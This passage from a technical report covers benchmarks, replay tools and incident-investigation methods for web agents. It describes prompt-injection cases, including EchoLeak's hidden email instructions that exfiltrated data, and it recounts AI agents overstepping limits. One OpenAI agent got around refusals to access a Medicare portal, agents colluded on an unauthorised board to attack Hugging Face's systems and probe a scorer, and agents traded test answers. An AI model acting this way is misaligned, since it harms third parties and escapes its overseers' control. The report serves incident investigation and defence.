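*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used six of these replicas to study indirect prompt injection. It added a module that records the time, the agent's reasoning and actions, a screenshot and the accessibility tree. In the main tests the agents read the accessibility tree, so a researcher can compare the text the model received with the screenshot, which shows what a person would have seen. Because the replicas are fixed, a researcher can also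 add one piece of text to a page and know that nothing else on it has changed.

Korgul and colleagues found that agents' results differed very little between screenshots, accessibility trees and HTML. They used a single version of each site and generally larger models than TimeWarp did, which may explain the apparent conflict with its results.

Researchers who freeze the pages still have to decide how to score a run. REAL's program was meant to score runs objectively, but *WAREX* (2025), a study of agent reliability, used a language model as the judge because it found the program less accurate. AGI Inc's *AGI SDK*, the software for running REAL, includes two sets of tasks and uses the older one by default, so a score means little without the version number.

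### Automatic copies of real sites

Building replicas by hand is slow. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automated the work and produced copies of 244 sites. A language model explores the real site in a browser and records its page structure, its images and what changes after each action. It then writes a local site that behaves the same way. A separate checker, usually the same model working in a fresh context, tests the copy against these records and sends faults back for repair. If the records don't show what should happen, the system visits the real site again. For 84 sites with cost records, the recorded model fees averaged $2.63 per site, though some fees were missing.

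Having a second model test the copy separately appears to matter. In 219 cases where the first model had approved its own copy, the second approved only 56. It rejected 139 and couldn't properly check the other 24 because the real site was blocked. The records contain evidence of a specific defect for only 39 of the rejections, so some of the others may have been mistaken.

Xie and colleagues compared their copies with those from WebHarbor, a project in which people and coding agents build copies together. The comparison covered five sites, using 14 saved pages to assess appearance and text and 30 planned tests to check buttons, forms and searches. For the first three measures in the table, 1 means identical. Text overlap is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the copy's words found in the original and R is the share of the original's words found in the copy.

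| Measure | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Structural similarity of the image | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Text overlap | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Pages reviewers judged closer to the original | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 (2 ties) |
| Interaction tests passed | 19 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The automatic copies looked more like the originals, but the WebHarbor copies worked better. The text scores are also less reliable than they seem, because the researchers extracted the original text with scripts switched off and the copied text with scripts on. A high average can hide a single important error, such as a wrong price. The copy of Best Buy's home page contains invented products.

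Automatic copying also depends on how a site treats the browser that copies it. When Xie and colleagues checked 12 live pages on five sites against existing copies, four pages blocked or challenged the browser, and four LinkedIn pages returned only a login or public landing page. The live Weather site opened with Hong Kong's forecast, while the existing copy showed New York's.

### What frozen sites leave out

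In the notation introduced earlier, a server returns S(v, t), which depends on the visitor and the time. A frozen site returns the same S to everyone, and this removes several causes of the differences described so far:

- **Personalisation:** every agent uses the same account, so there is no member's price that Marta sees and her agent doesn't.
- **Real servers:** REAL keeps its data in the browser, so it can't reproduce the case in which a shop raises the price in its database while Daniel's page still shows £48. An automatic copy can have its own server, but the model that wrote it could only infer the original's rules from outside.
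- **Other users:** nobody else buys the last coffee grinder or posts a new review.
- **Treatment by visitor type:** the site doesn't block agents or serve them a special page, so a test can't reveal cloaking.

Researchers can add some of the variation of live websites to frozen ones. REAL has settings for slow responses, failed bookings and different ride prices, and the test pages by Jiang and colleagues changed on a fixed schedule. But researchers have to think of each problem in advance, and a live site can produce problems that nobody expected.

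Live benchmarks also leave out some sites and actions. He et al. excluded sites that require a login, and many of their "book a hotel" tasks only ask the agent to find a hotel. Frozen sites are better for testing the final and riskiest steps, because an agent can complete a purchase on a replica without charging anyone.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

A researcher who calls a test reproducible may mean that the agent gets the same page state, that it takes the same action, or that it succeeds at the same rate over many runs.

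| Method | Same page state | Same action | Same success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | No | No | Only roughly, over a short period with the same judge |
| Emergence WebVoyager | No, but similar difficulty | No | More closely, until the sites change |
| TimeWarp | Yes, within each version | Not guaranteed | Yes, within each version, given enough runs |
| REAL and TRAP | Yes, with the same settings | Not guaranteed | Yes, given enough runs and the same scoring |
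| WebAnything | Yes for the copy, not for the original | Not guaranteed | Yes for the copy, given enough runs and the same scoring |

A frozen site guarantees the same page state only as long as the agent repeats its earlier actions. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark with ten deterministic sites, states this condition and notes that complete runs may still differ because the model's output varies. One different click can take the agent to a different page, and the two runs may have little in common after that.

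A success rate can stay stable even when individual runs differ, but measuring it takes many runs. If a model had a 41% chance of completing each of REAL's 112 tasks, two full runs would typically differ by about 5 percentage points by chance. The real variation is probably smaller, because a model completes some tasks every time and others never. Even so, the published gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro was three tasks, too small to show which model was better.

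The scoring rules must also stay the same. Xie and colleagues rescored a trained model's existing answers to 325 information tasks on another frozen benchmark, this time ignoring formatting errors. The number of answers marked correct rose from 39 to 105.

A stable success rate is usually enough to choose between two agents. Marta's question about the kettle concerns a single purchase, so she needs the page state from her agent's own visit, which she can't get from a benchmark or from a copy of the shop made afterwards.

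## Recording and replaying an agent's run

To find out why her agent bought kettle B, Marta needs a trace of that run, which is a timestamped record of the inputs, reasoning text, actions and tool results. Replay means running the agent's steps again from the trace, using recorded responses instead of live ones. Developers and researchers published several replay tools in 2026. Some reproduce a past run exactly, while others change one recorded input and call the model again to see whether its action changes.

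### Why the same input can give different answers

The recording has to include the model's responses as well as the pages, because the same input may not produce the same output twice. Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a lower-scoring one. At temperature zero the model always picks the top-scoring token, so identical inputs should give identical outputs, but on a hosted model they sometimes don't.

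The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

Rounding wouldn't make results vary if the additions always came in the same order. In a test described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, one large matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time. The order changes because a hosted service groups requests from many users into batches, and the chip splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. Marta's request might share a batch with three others at 9:00 and with thirty at 9:01. *The Token Not Taken*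 (2026) explains that the calculation can be fully repeatable for a given batch, but the user doesn't control which batch the request joins.

These differences are tiny, and they change the output only when two tokens have almost equal scores. Once a token changes, the rest of the answer builds on different text. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum, the Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different completions. When it used software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's service with thousands of completions and a fixed seed, which fixes the random numbers used in sampling. Differences were rare and concentrated at a few token positions. The two findings are compatible because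 changing a single token is enough to make a completion different.

Providers could remove this source of variation, but their throughput would fall. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss at about 61.5% for the Lab's first version and about 34% for a later one. Customers of a hosted model have to accept whatever the provider offers, and tianpan.co's *Deterministic Replay* (2026) notes that Anthropic's documentation doesn't promise fully repeatable output even at temperature zero. Replay tools avoid the problem by saving the model's response and reusing it instead of running the model again.

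### Serving stored responses

Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes ActiveGraph, an open-source program that runs agents and writes every event to a log. It never edits earlier entries. Replay relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Changing even one character of the data gives a different code. The mechanism has four steps:

1. Before calling the model, the program hashes the whole request: the standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's name, the available tools and the required output format.
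2. It sends the request and stores the response under that hash.
3. When the agent uses a tool, for example to fetch a page, the program stores the result under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments, such as the address.
4. During replay, the agent's code runs again and builds its requests. When a request's hash matches a stored one, the program returns the stored response without contacting the model or the website.

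A replay of Marta's run would therefore end with kettle B even if the shop had closed. Nakajima's demonstration is an investment research task with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs of it, both using responses supplied with the software, produced byte-identical logs. This confirms that the program handles stored responses consistently, but doesn't test whether a recording of a live run would be complete.

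ActiveGraph has two replay modes. In strict mode, it compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. In permissive mode, the default when someone loads a run, it makes a fresh model call whenever a request no longer matches, for instance after a developer edits a prompt. If the agent's code reads the current time, a permissive replay can finish without an error, while a strict one stops and identifies the event that changed. Strict mode is better for investigations because a permissive replay can mix old responses with new ones.

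Permissive replay could also make a shopping agent place a second order, because a fresh call may return a new action and a scaffold connected to the real shop might carry it out. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder designed with this risk in mind. By default, its replay fails if the agent makes a call with no recorded response. A tool that reads or changes outside data can run live only if the operator has permitted that kind of effect.

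Web agents often read the same page more than once. Suppose Daniel's agent opens the coffee grinder's page and reads £48, then reloads it and reads £55. Both requests have the same tool name and address, so they have the same hash. If the store kept only one response per hash, it would return the same price both times and the replay would miss the price change. So the recorder also needs to keep the order of the calls.

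### Replaying from a cut point

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a recorder that numbers its calls, so that a model's first and second responses have separate entries. Each entry holds the input, the output and details such as the model version. In a full replay, every call returns its recorded output. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses some calls to run live with new code, and the rest return their recorded outputs.

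This lets a developer test a repair against a real incident. After Daniel's agent paid £55, for example, its developer might add a price check to the purchase tool. The developer could replay the recorded £48 reading and the model's recorded decision to buy, rather than wait for the model to make the same decision again, and run only the updated tool against a test shop that charges £55. If the tool blocks the purchase, the repair works in that case.

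Chawla and Koul tried this on six recorded failures. In one, a trading agent received a request worth about $1,000 and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The cut-point tests failed the faulty tool and passed the repaired one in all six cases. A simpler method that returned every recorded output failed both versions, because the repaired tool never ran.

The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests caught 51. Of the 141 they missed, 110 couldn't affect the result on the recorded input, and the other 31 altered details such as a status label but still blocked the unsafe action. However, each test covers only one input, so a price check that passes at £55 might still fail when a shop lists prices in euros.

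All six cases used simulated models, so they don't show how well Chronicle works with a hosted model. Chronicle stops if a call that it serves from the record occurs more or fewer times than in the recorded run, but it can miss a change in the order of calls.

An exact replay shows what the agent did, but not why. Marta could replay her agent's purchase a hundred times and get kettle B every time, because the program returns the same stored answer. The replays can't tell her whether the original choice was almost certain or a one-in-ten draw. They also can't show whether the "Top pick" badge affected it. If she deletes the badge from the stored page, the request no longer matches the stored response, and only a new call to the model can show what it would have done.

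### Changing one input and calling the model again

A counterfactual replay makes that fresh call. The investigator changes one recorded input and checks whether the model's action changes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, represents a run as:

τ = [s_0, (a_1, o_1), (a_2, o_2), …, (a_n, o_n), y]

Here a_k is the agent's action at step k, o_k is the tool result that follows, and y is the outcome's score, from 0 to 1. The state s_k is everything the model bases its decision on at step k, including its instructions, tools and message history. Shah's program restores s_k, makes one change and lets the agent continue, then repeats this many times to get a distribution of outcomes.

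The program can intervene in five ways. It can sample the action again with nothing else changed, force a different action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model. For a web agent, replacing a tool result can mean supplying a different page.

It can be hard to find the step that caused a failure. Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides to give a refund because of an injected instruction, and then issues it. The last step moves the money, but it only carries out the earlier decision. Redrawing each step in turn doesn't directly identify the cause, because redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so a harmless order lookup can seem to affect the outcome. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome.

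Shah tested the method on small artificial processes with known causes. In a three-step process, it correctly identified the middle step as decisive. In another process, the failure required two steps to go wrong together, so Shah used Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over different combinations of the other steps. The two responsible steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and a third received almost nothing. The total was 0.909, and the correct value was 0.91. These results support the calculations, but they don't show how well the method finds causes in real agents' runs.

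A basic check is the action-match rate, the share of replayed calls that return the recorded action when nothing has changed. Shah's program reports this rate, but the study gives no figure for it. Shah says only that a local model with a fixed seed replays exactly when it handles one request at a time.

### What counts as the same action

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) reports how often agents repeated themselves in 2,957 runs on invented finance tasks. In one set of 50 data-quality cases, each run three times, Claude Sonnet 4 recorded the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. For one case, a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that alerts a person.

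Consistency figures also depend on the number of runs, and mean little without it. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent with a 90% chance of giving one answer and a 10% chance of another would give the same answer every time in 73% of three-run tests, but in only 43% of eight-run tests.

An investigator should therefore decide in advance which differences matter. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose treating two results as equivalent if they share the properties that later steps use. For Marta's purchase, those would be the product, price, seller and delivery date. The code that identifies the "Buy" button can change every time the page loads, so a different code wouldn't count as a different action.

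### The need for a control

Even a clearly defined change in action may be chance, so the investigator also has to replay the original input. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built this control into a test of how well models diagnose failed runs. A model picks one step and suggests a replacement action, and the original agent continues from there five times. The agent also continues five times from its own original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

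repair effect = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The best of 13 models achieved an average effect of 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures. Without help, the agents recovered in an average of 3.5% of replays, partly because Canale and Soulis kept only failures in which the agent recovered in at most 20% of trial replays. In an ordinary incident the agent may recover much more often, and without the control an investigator would credit those recoveries to the change.

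The researchers could let the agent continue because its environment was a simulated retailer's back office. Before each change, they reran the recorded actions and checked every result matched byte for byte. Nobody outside a live shop can restore it to an earlier state. If the model selects a different link during a counterfactual replay, the trace may not contain the linked page. The investigator then has to stop at that first different action or continue on a frozen copy of the site.

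*Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes an intervention close to what Marta would need. It deletes one of ten documents shown to a search agent, keeps the recorded steps before that point and lets the agent continue. The study attributes any later change in the agent's behaviour to the missing document. That attribution is safe only if repeated runs with all ten documents show how much the agent's behaviour varies without the deletion.

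### Forty replays of one purchase

Suppose Marta's recorder kept the complete model input from the moment her agent bought kettle B. In that input, kettle A costs €38 and kettle B costs €36. Marta opened the page at the same moment and saved a copy, which shows A at €32 and B at €36.

An investigator sends the recorded input to the same model version 20 times. He then replaces the page text with the text that the same scaffold extracts from Marta's copy, and sends the changed input 20 times. He only records the action the model returns and doesn't carry it out, so nothing is bought. Dreadnode's *Resampling & Replay*, the documentation for the AgentLens tool, lists these two methods as the cheapest ways to re-run an agent, since neither executes any tools.

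With the agent view, the model buys kettle B in 16 of 20 replays. With the human view substituted, it does so in 3 of 20. The difference is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, with a standard error of:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.12

The 95% margin is about ±0.235, which gives an interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.89. This simple formula is inexact for such small samples, and a better-suited method based on Wilson intervals gives about 0.35 to 0.80. Under either method, chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

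The result is good evidence that the difference between the two pages made this model more likely to buy kettle B. If 80 of 100 runs with the agent view end in buying B, and 15 of 100 do with the human view, then at least 65 of the 80 purchases depended on that difference. If the measured rates are accurate, the chance that Marta's own purchase depended on it is at least 81%.

The price of kettle A is the obvious explanation, but the two pages may also differ in their delivery terms or the order of the products. To isolate the price, the investigator would take the agent view, change only €38 to €32 and run another 20 replays. If the investigator tested 20 irrelevant details separately at the usual 5% threshold, about one would seem to matter by chance. Separate tests could also miss two details that matter only in combination.

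He passed both pages through the same scaffold, so the comparison covers only what the server sent. It can't be used to measure the effect of a price shown in a photo, because the scaffold never extracts that price. He could measure that effect by adding the missing words to the agent view.

The replays also can't show why the shop sent two prices. They don't show that Marta would have bought kettle A either, because the second set measures what the model does with her page. The investigator needs more than five replays in each group, because at the same rates five would give a margin of about 0.47 either way, too wide to conclude much about a single incident. Canale and Soulis could use five because they averaged over many failures.

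### Four levels of capture

The investigator could run this test only because the recorder had kept the complete model input, and many recorders keep less. The table compares four levels of capture, assuming each also includes the address and time of the visit.

| Question | Address only | Server response | Extracted text and screenshot | Complete model input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the server send the agent? | No | Yes | Only what the scaffold extracted or the browser displayed | Only what reached the model |
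| What page content did the model receive? | No | Only if someone can repeat the scaffold's extraction | Usually, unless the scaffold shortened it afterwards | Yes |
| What were the user's request, the standing instructions and the earlier steps? | No | No | No | Yes, as far as the model received them |
| How likely was the action on that input? | No | No | No | Yes, while the model version is available |
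| Would a different page have changed the action? | No | No | No | Yes, with enough replays |

The saved screenshot helps show how the agent's page looked, but an agent that works from screenshots may have received a smaller version of it.

The complete model input doesn't contain everything in the server response. In Saxton's test, for example, it would have omitted two of the six planted instructions. An operator needs both records to know what the server sent and what the model received. None of the four levels shows what the server sent to people, so finding that out requires fetching a second copy at the same time.

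A complete trace also has to include images, tool definitions, the model version and its settings. Mandl and colleagues would add any approvals and the checks that a result passed, so that an auditor can see why someone accepted it. They think this matters more than reproducing the model's output word for word. Their proposal is conceptual and they didn't test it, but the point holds for simple disputes. If Marta's trace shows kettle A at €38, she may have her answer without replaying the run.

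Some recorders save space or protect privacy by keeping only a hash of a tool's result. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder does this for certain tools by default, so it can't return those results during replay. Khatchadourian points out that a hash can help detect a change but can't explain it. Marta could use one to check whether her saved page is identical to the agent's, but if the pages differ, she couldn't work out from the hash which price had changed.

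### Logs with empty tool outputs

A log can have all the right fields and still be useless as evidence. Khatchadourian found that the software behind his experiments had rewritten the logs of cases in which the agent's decision changed between runs, leaving empty lists where the tool outputs should have been. An investigator would want those outputs to see whether a different tool result had led to a different decision. Khatchadourian couldn't use these logs to check whether evidence supported the agents' answers.

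The logs also gave a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software had never sent that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it recorded the last option on its list, and the logs don't distinguish these entries from real decisions. Some of the agreement behind the 84% figure may therefore have come from the software rather than the model.

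An empty result in a web agent's trace could mean that the page had no text, the server refused the request or the recorder failed. A recorder should store these as separate outcomes and save the settings actually sent to the model. Operators can run a strict replay soon after recording, while they can still fix the recorder. The replay would reveal missing outputs if the agent's later steps depended on them, but not necessarily a wrongly logged temperature, because it never contacts the model.

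### Retired model versions

Full replay still works after a company withdraws a model, because it needs only the stored responses. A counterfactual replay needs the model itself, and a newer version is not a reliable substitute because it may behave quite differently, as the two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash did in ACES.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that providers can alter a hosted model without notice, and describes rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment. Khatchadourian notes that the short names of locally run models don't identify one fixed set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. An operator who runs an open-weight model can store the weights with the trace, but anyone who depends on a hosted model should run the replays soon after an incident.

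Replaying the unchanged input is a partial check for hidden changes. If 20 replays never return the recorded action, the model may have changed, or the original action may have been unlikely. An action with a 14% chance per replay would fail to appear in 20 replays about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even if the action reappears, the model could have changed in ways that make it more or less frequent.

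### Private data in recordings

The most useful recordings are also the most intrusive. A recording of everything Marta's agent received as input could include her home address, order history and payment details. If the agent also reads her email, a screenshot may contain messages from people who never agreed to be recorded.

Chawla and Koul's recorder removes secrets before it saves anything, but automatic removal is unreliable. Seyedkazemi Ardebili says his recorder's standard scanner can miss several things, including passwords, some kinds of login token and personal data in general. Operators can add a separate filter for personal data. Choosing a lower capture level doesn't protect the user, because the recorder stores the content of model calls at every level.

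Removing private data can also spoil a replay. If the shop sets its delivery charge by postcode and the recorder has deleted Marta's, the model no longer receives the input it acted on. A made-up postcode in the same format may not match the delivery charge on the page. One solution is to keep an encrypted original for investigations and a redacted copy for routine debugging, and to limit who can open the original and how long it is kept.

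Counterfactual replay exposes the data again. The test on Marta's purchase would send her details to the model's provider 40 times, unless the investigator could run the model locally. Operators can measure the effect of redaction beforehand on test accounts with invented personal details. If the agent acts the same way on the original and redacted inputs over many replays, the redacted copy is probably good enough for similar tasks.

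## What investigators need after an incident, and what they have had

The investigator in Marta's case had what he needed because her recorder had kept the complete model input. After a real incident, the records are usually spread among the website, the company that runs the agent and the company that hosts the model. Any of them may delete its records before anyone asks for them, so an investigator needs to know early which records could help answer which questions.

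*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposed a framework for investigating incidents involving AI agents. It defines an incident as any event in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm, such as an unauthorised purchase. The framework draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts look beyond a pilot's error for causes such as poor supervision or company policy.

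### Three kinds of cause

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between runs. They include the data, feedback and methods used to train it, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to a particular run and concern the task, the tools or the information available. For example, the user's request may be vague, a tool may be out of service, or a web page may contain false or malicious text.

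Cognitive errors are failures at one of four stages: observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that adds card payments to a website. The agent makes an observation error if it overlooks part of the existing code and plans a duplicate, and an understanding error if it doesn't grasp that subscribers pay repeatedly. It makes a decision-making error if it builds its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists, and an execution error if it leaves out the code that handles failed payments. Ezell and colleagues use these labels to describe flaws in what the agent does, and don't claim that it thinks as a person does.

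One incident can have causes of all three kinds. Suppose an agent reads an injected instruction and sends its user's data to a stranger. The page contained the instruction (contextual), the scaffold failed to filter it (system), and the model treated it as an order (cognitive). Separating the causes helps because different people can act on them. The developer can improve the filter, and the company running the agent can block the website.

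### When a view difference looks like an agent's mistake

A view difference is easy to misclassify. In every case in the table below, Marta's agent has bought kettle B at €36, and the page she opens afterwards shows kettle A at €32. With only that page to go on, she will probably conclude each time that the agent overlooked or ignored the lower price.

| What happened | Cause in the framework | Records needed to establish it |
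|---|---|---|
| The server sent the agent a price of €38 for A and sent Marta €32 | Contextual (information) | The server's responses to both visits |
| The scaffold left out the banner that gave the price as €32 | System (scaffold) | The server's response and the model input |
| The price fell to €32 after the agent had read the page | Contextual (information) | The model input with its time, and the shop's price history |
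| The model received the €32 price but missed it | Cognitive (observation) | The model input and the reasoning text |
| The model took account of the €32 price but gave more weight to B's badge | Cognitive (decision-making) | The model input and repeated runs without the badge |

Only the fourth case is an observation error. In the first and third, the agent read its page correctly, and the cause was what the page contained at that moment. The second is a system factor because the same scaffold would probably drop similar banners on other pages.

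Ezell and colleagues also list which records are relevant to each kind of cause. They treat external information, such as the content of a web page, as evidence about contextual factors only. Marta's case suggests that it's just as necessary for cognitive errors, because nobody can show that an agent overlooked a price without first checking that the price was in its input. The model's reasoning text is a poor substitute, since the model may have made up a €38 price that appears there.

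### What to report and what to keep

The framework sorts the records into three groups. Developers and deployers (the companies that put an agent into use) would include some records in an incident report and give more sensitive ones only to investigators who ask for them.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or parts that reveal nothing private | All inputs and outputs of the model and the scaffold, with times and identifiers |
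| System documentation and access | Public documents, the exact model and system version, and settings such as temperature | Training and design documents and a log of changes, plus secure access to the model in severe cases |
| Tool information | What each tool was, what it let the agent do and what it collected about the user | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

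Tool information is especially useful for detecting view differences. It includes the location or browsing history that a website could have used to personalise its page, and any paywall or bot check the agent met. These details help establish who the visitor v was in the earlier notation S(v, t).

Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to archived copies of public material about tools, such as instructions and privacy policies, from the time of the incident. This works less well for a product page, because the shop may have sent the archive's crawler a different price than it sent the agent.

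They illustrate the framework with one case and don't test whether two investigators using it would reach the same diagnosis.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs described in 2025. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after researchers reported it.

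The public record was enough for Ezell and colleagues to suggest a cause in each category. Copilot's scaffold had not blocked the malicious text coming in or the confidential data going out. An attacker could send a message to an inbox that Copilot read. The model had either failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or recognised the difference and complied anyway.

Investigators couldn't tell whether the model mistook the email's text for the user's request or recognised it as untrusted and obeyed it anyway. The answer affects the repair, because clearer labels on untrusted text might help in the first case but would do little in the second. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning text. To judge whether a reworded email would still get through, they would also need documents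 describing Microsoft's defences before and after the repair.

EchoLeak resembles the hidden text on Saxton's bin-collection page, but Ezell and colleagues say that the content of emails that could trigger the fault is poorly characterised. The public record therefore doesn't show exactly how the agent view and the human view differed.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health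 and Welfare.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
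| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI held the records of the agent's run and found the incident when it later reviewed what it called "billions" of evaluation and training runs. Services Australia controlled the server but hadn't noticed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had not detected it.

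OpenAI's email gives the most detailed public account of what the agent did. According to the company's security team, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The team found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up continuing access. These findings come from the company whose agent was at fault, and they are only as reliable as its logs. OpenAI offered Services Australia supporting evidence, which the agency had a chance to compare with the server's records.

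By 25 September, neither side had released the agent's logs and the portal was offline, so outsiders could examine neither. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, therefore used archived copies of the site. He argued that the agent might have gone where the portal's own code directed it, without having to bypass anything. He also suggested that the files it reportedly wrote to the server might have been charts that the portal generated automatically.

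OpenAI's email, which Martin doesn't cite, fits badly with this explanation. It describes a test file that the agent created and read back, not an automatic chart, and Services Australia's staff confirmed a vulnerability. The archived script that Martin links to dates from April 2025, so it doesn't show how the portal behaved during the incident in June 2026. The emails are better evidence, but they don't settle everything, and Martin was right that the public had no logs to check the government's account against.

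The biggest uncertainty concerns the agent's decision. Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. Ezell and colleagues count being wrong about which actions are legal as a decision-making error, and that may apply here. Or the agent may have processed the refusals as technical faults, which would be an error of understanding. Its reasoning text might help distinguish the two, but OpenAI had not published it when Martin wrote.

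There is no known evidence that a view difference caused the incident. Even by Martin's account, the portal's code sent people and agents to the same place.

The government also commissioned a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says that the government released the review's 18 recommendations in November but not its findings. Services Australia, which had missed the breach, helped to carry out the review. Without the findings, outsiders can't judge how critically the review treated the agency.

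### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it. OpenAI separately found unusual activity in its own evaluation.

Hugging Face had records of the attack on its systems, and OpenAI had the records of the evaluation. Nothing in the traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

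OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from the traffic that reached its servers.

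METR was less certain about the attack's purpose, but concluded that it seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. Investigators can count messages and participants in a log, but they have to infer purpose from what the agents wrote and did, and an agent's written reasons may not be what caused its actions.

Researchers elsewhere can compare the three reports with one another and with Hugging Face's account, so they have much more information than they had about the Medicare breach. They would need the underlying logs to check METR's interpretation fully. As with the Medicare breach, nobody is known to have traced this one to a view difference.

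### What websites can learn from their logs

A website's access log typically lists the time of each request, the visitor's network address, the declared browser and the page requested. Investigators can use it to confirm that an agent visited, but it doesn't usually include a copy of the page the site sent back. To show which price Marta's agent received, a shop would have to work it out from its price history and its rules for pricing to different visitors.

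OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses requested from them, and that an address can contain more than a destination. If an injected instruction makes an agent add its user's private data to a link, the receiving site's log may be good evidence of the leak, but it is also another copy of the data, held by someone the user never chose to trust.

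A site can learn more about where an agent came from if the agent signs its requests. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists an address where websites can get the keys to verify that agent's signatures, and classes the agent as one that end users can control. A shop could therefore confirm that a request came from ChatGPT agent, but the signature alone wouldn't show which user had sent it.

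Agents can also leave traces in public. Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a wiki to trade answers on a timed test. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, then had his own agent search for the odd names those agents had given themselves and the phrases they reused. A group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Shared phrases are weak evidence here too, and this method can't find an agent that only reads pages.

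Investigators can sometimes check public records against private ones. Martin reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used records from the website urlquery.net to identify agents probing three organisations in May and June 2026. Transluce linked these agents to groups that others had attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that much of the activity overlapped with cases already under review. One of the three organisations was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and the documents tabled two months later also describe an OpenAI agent's attempt to get data there.

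### Tracing an agent to its owner

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect what a website observes with what a model provider has logged. Their protocol uses canaries, which are distinctive pieces of content that an agent will pass on to its model. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, would make the request on the victim's behalf:

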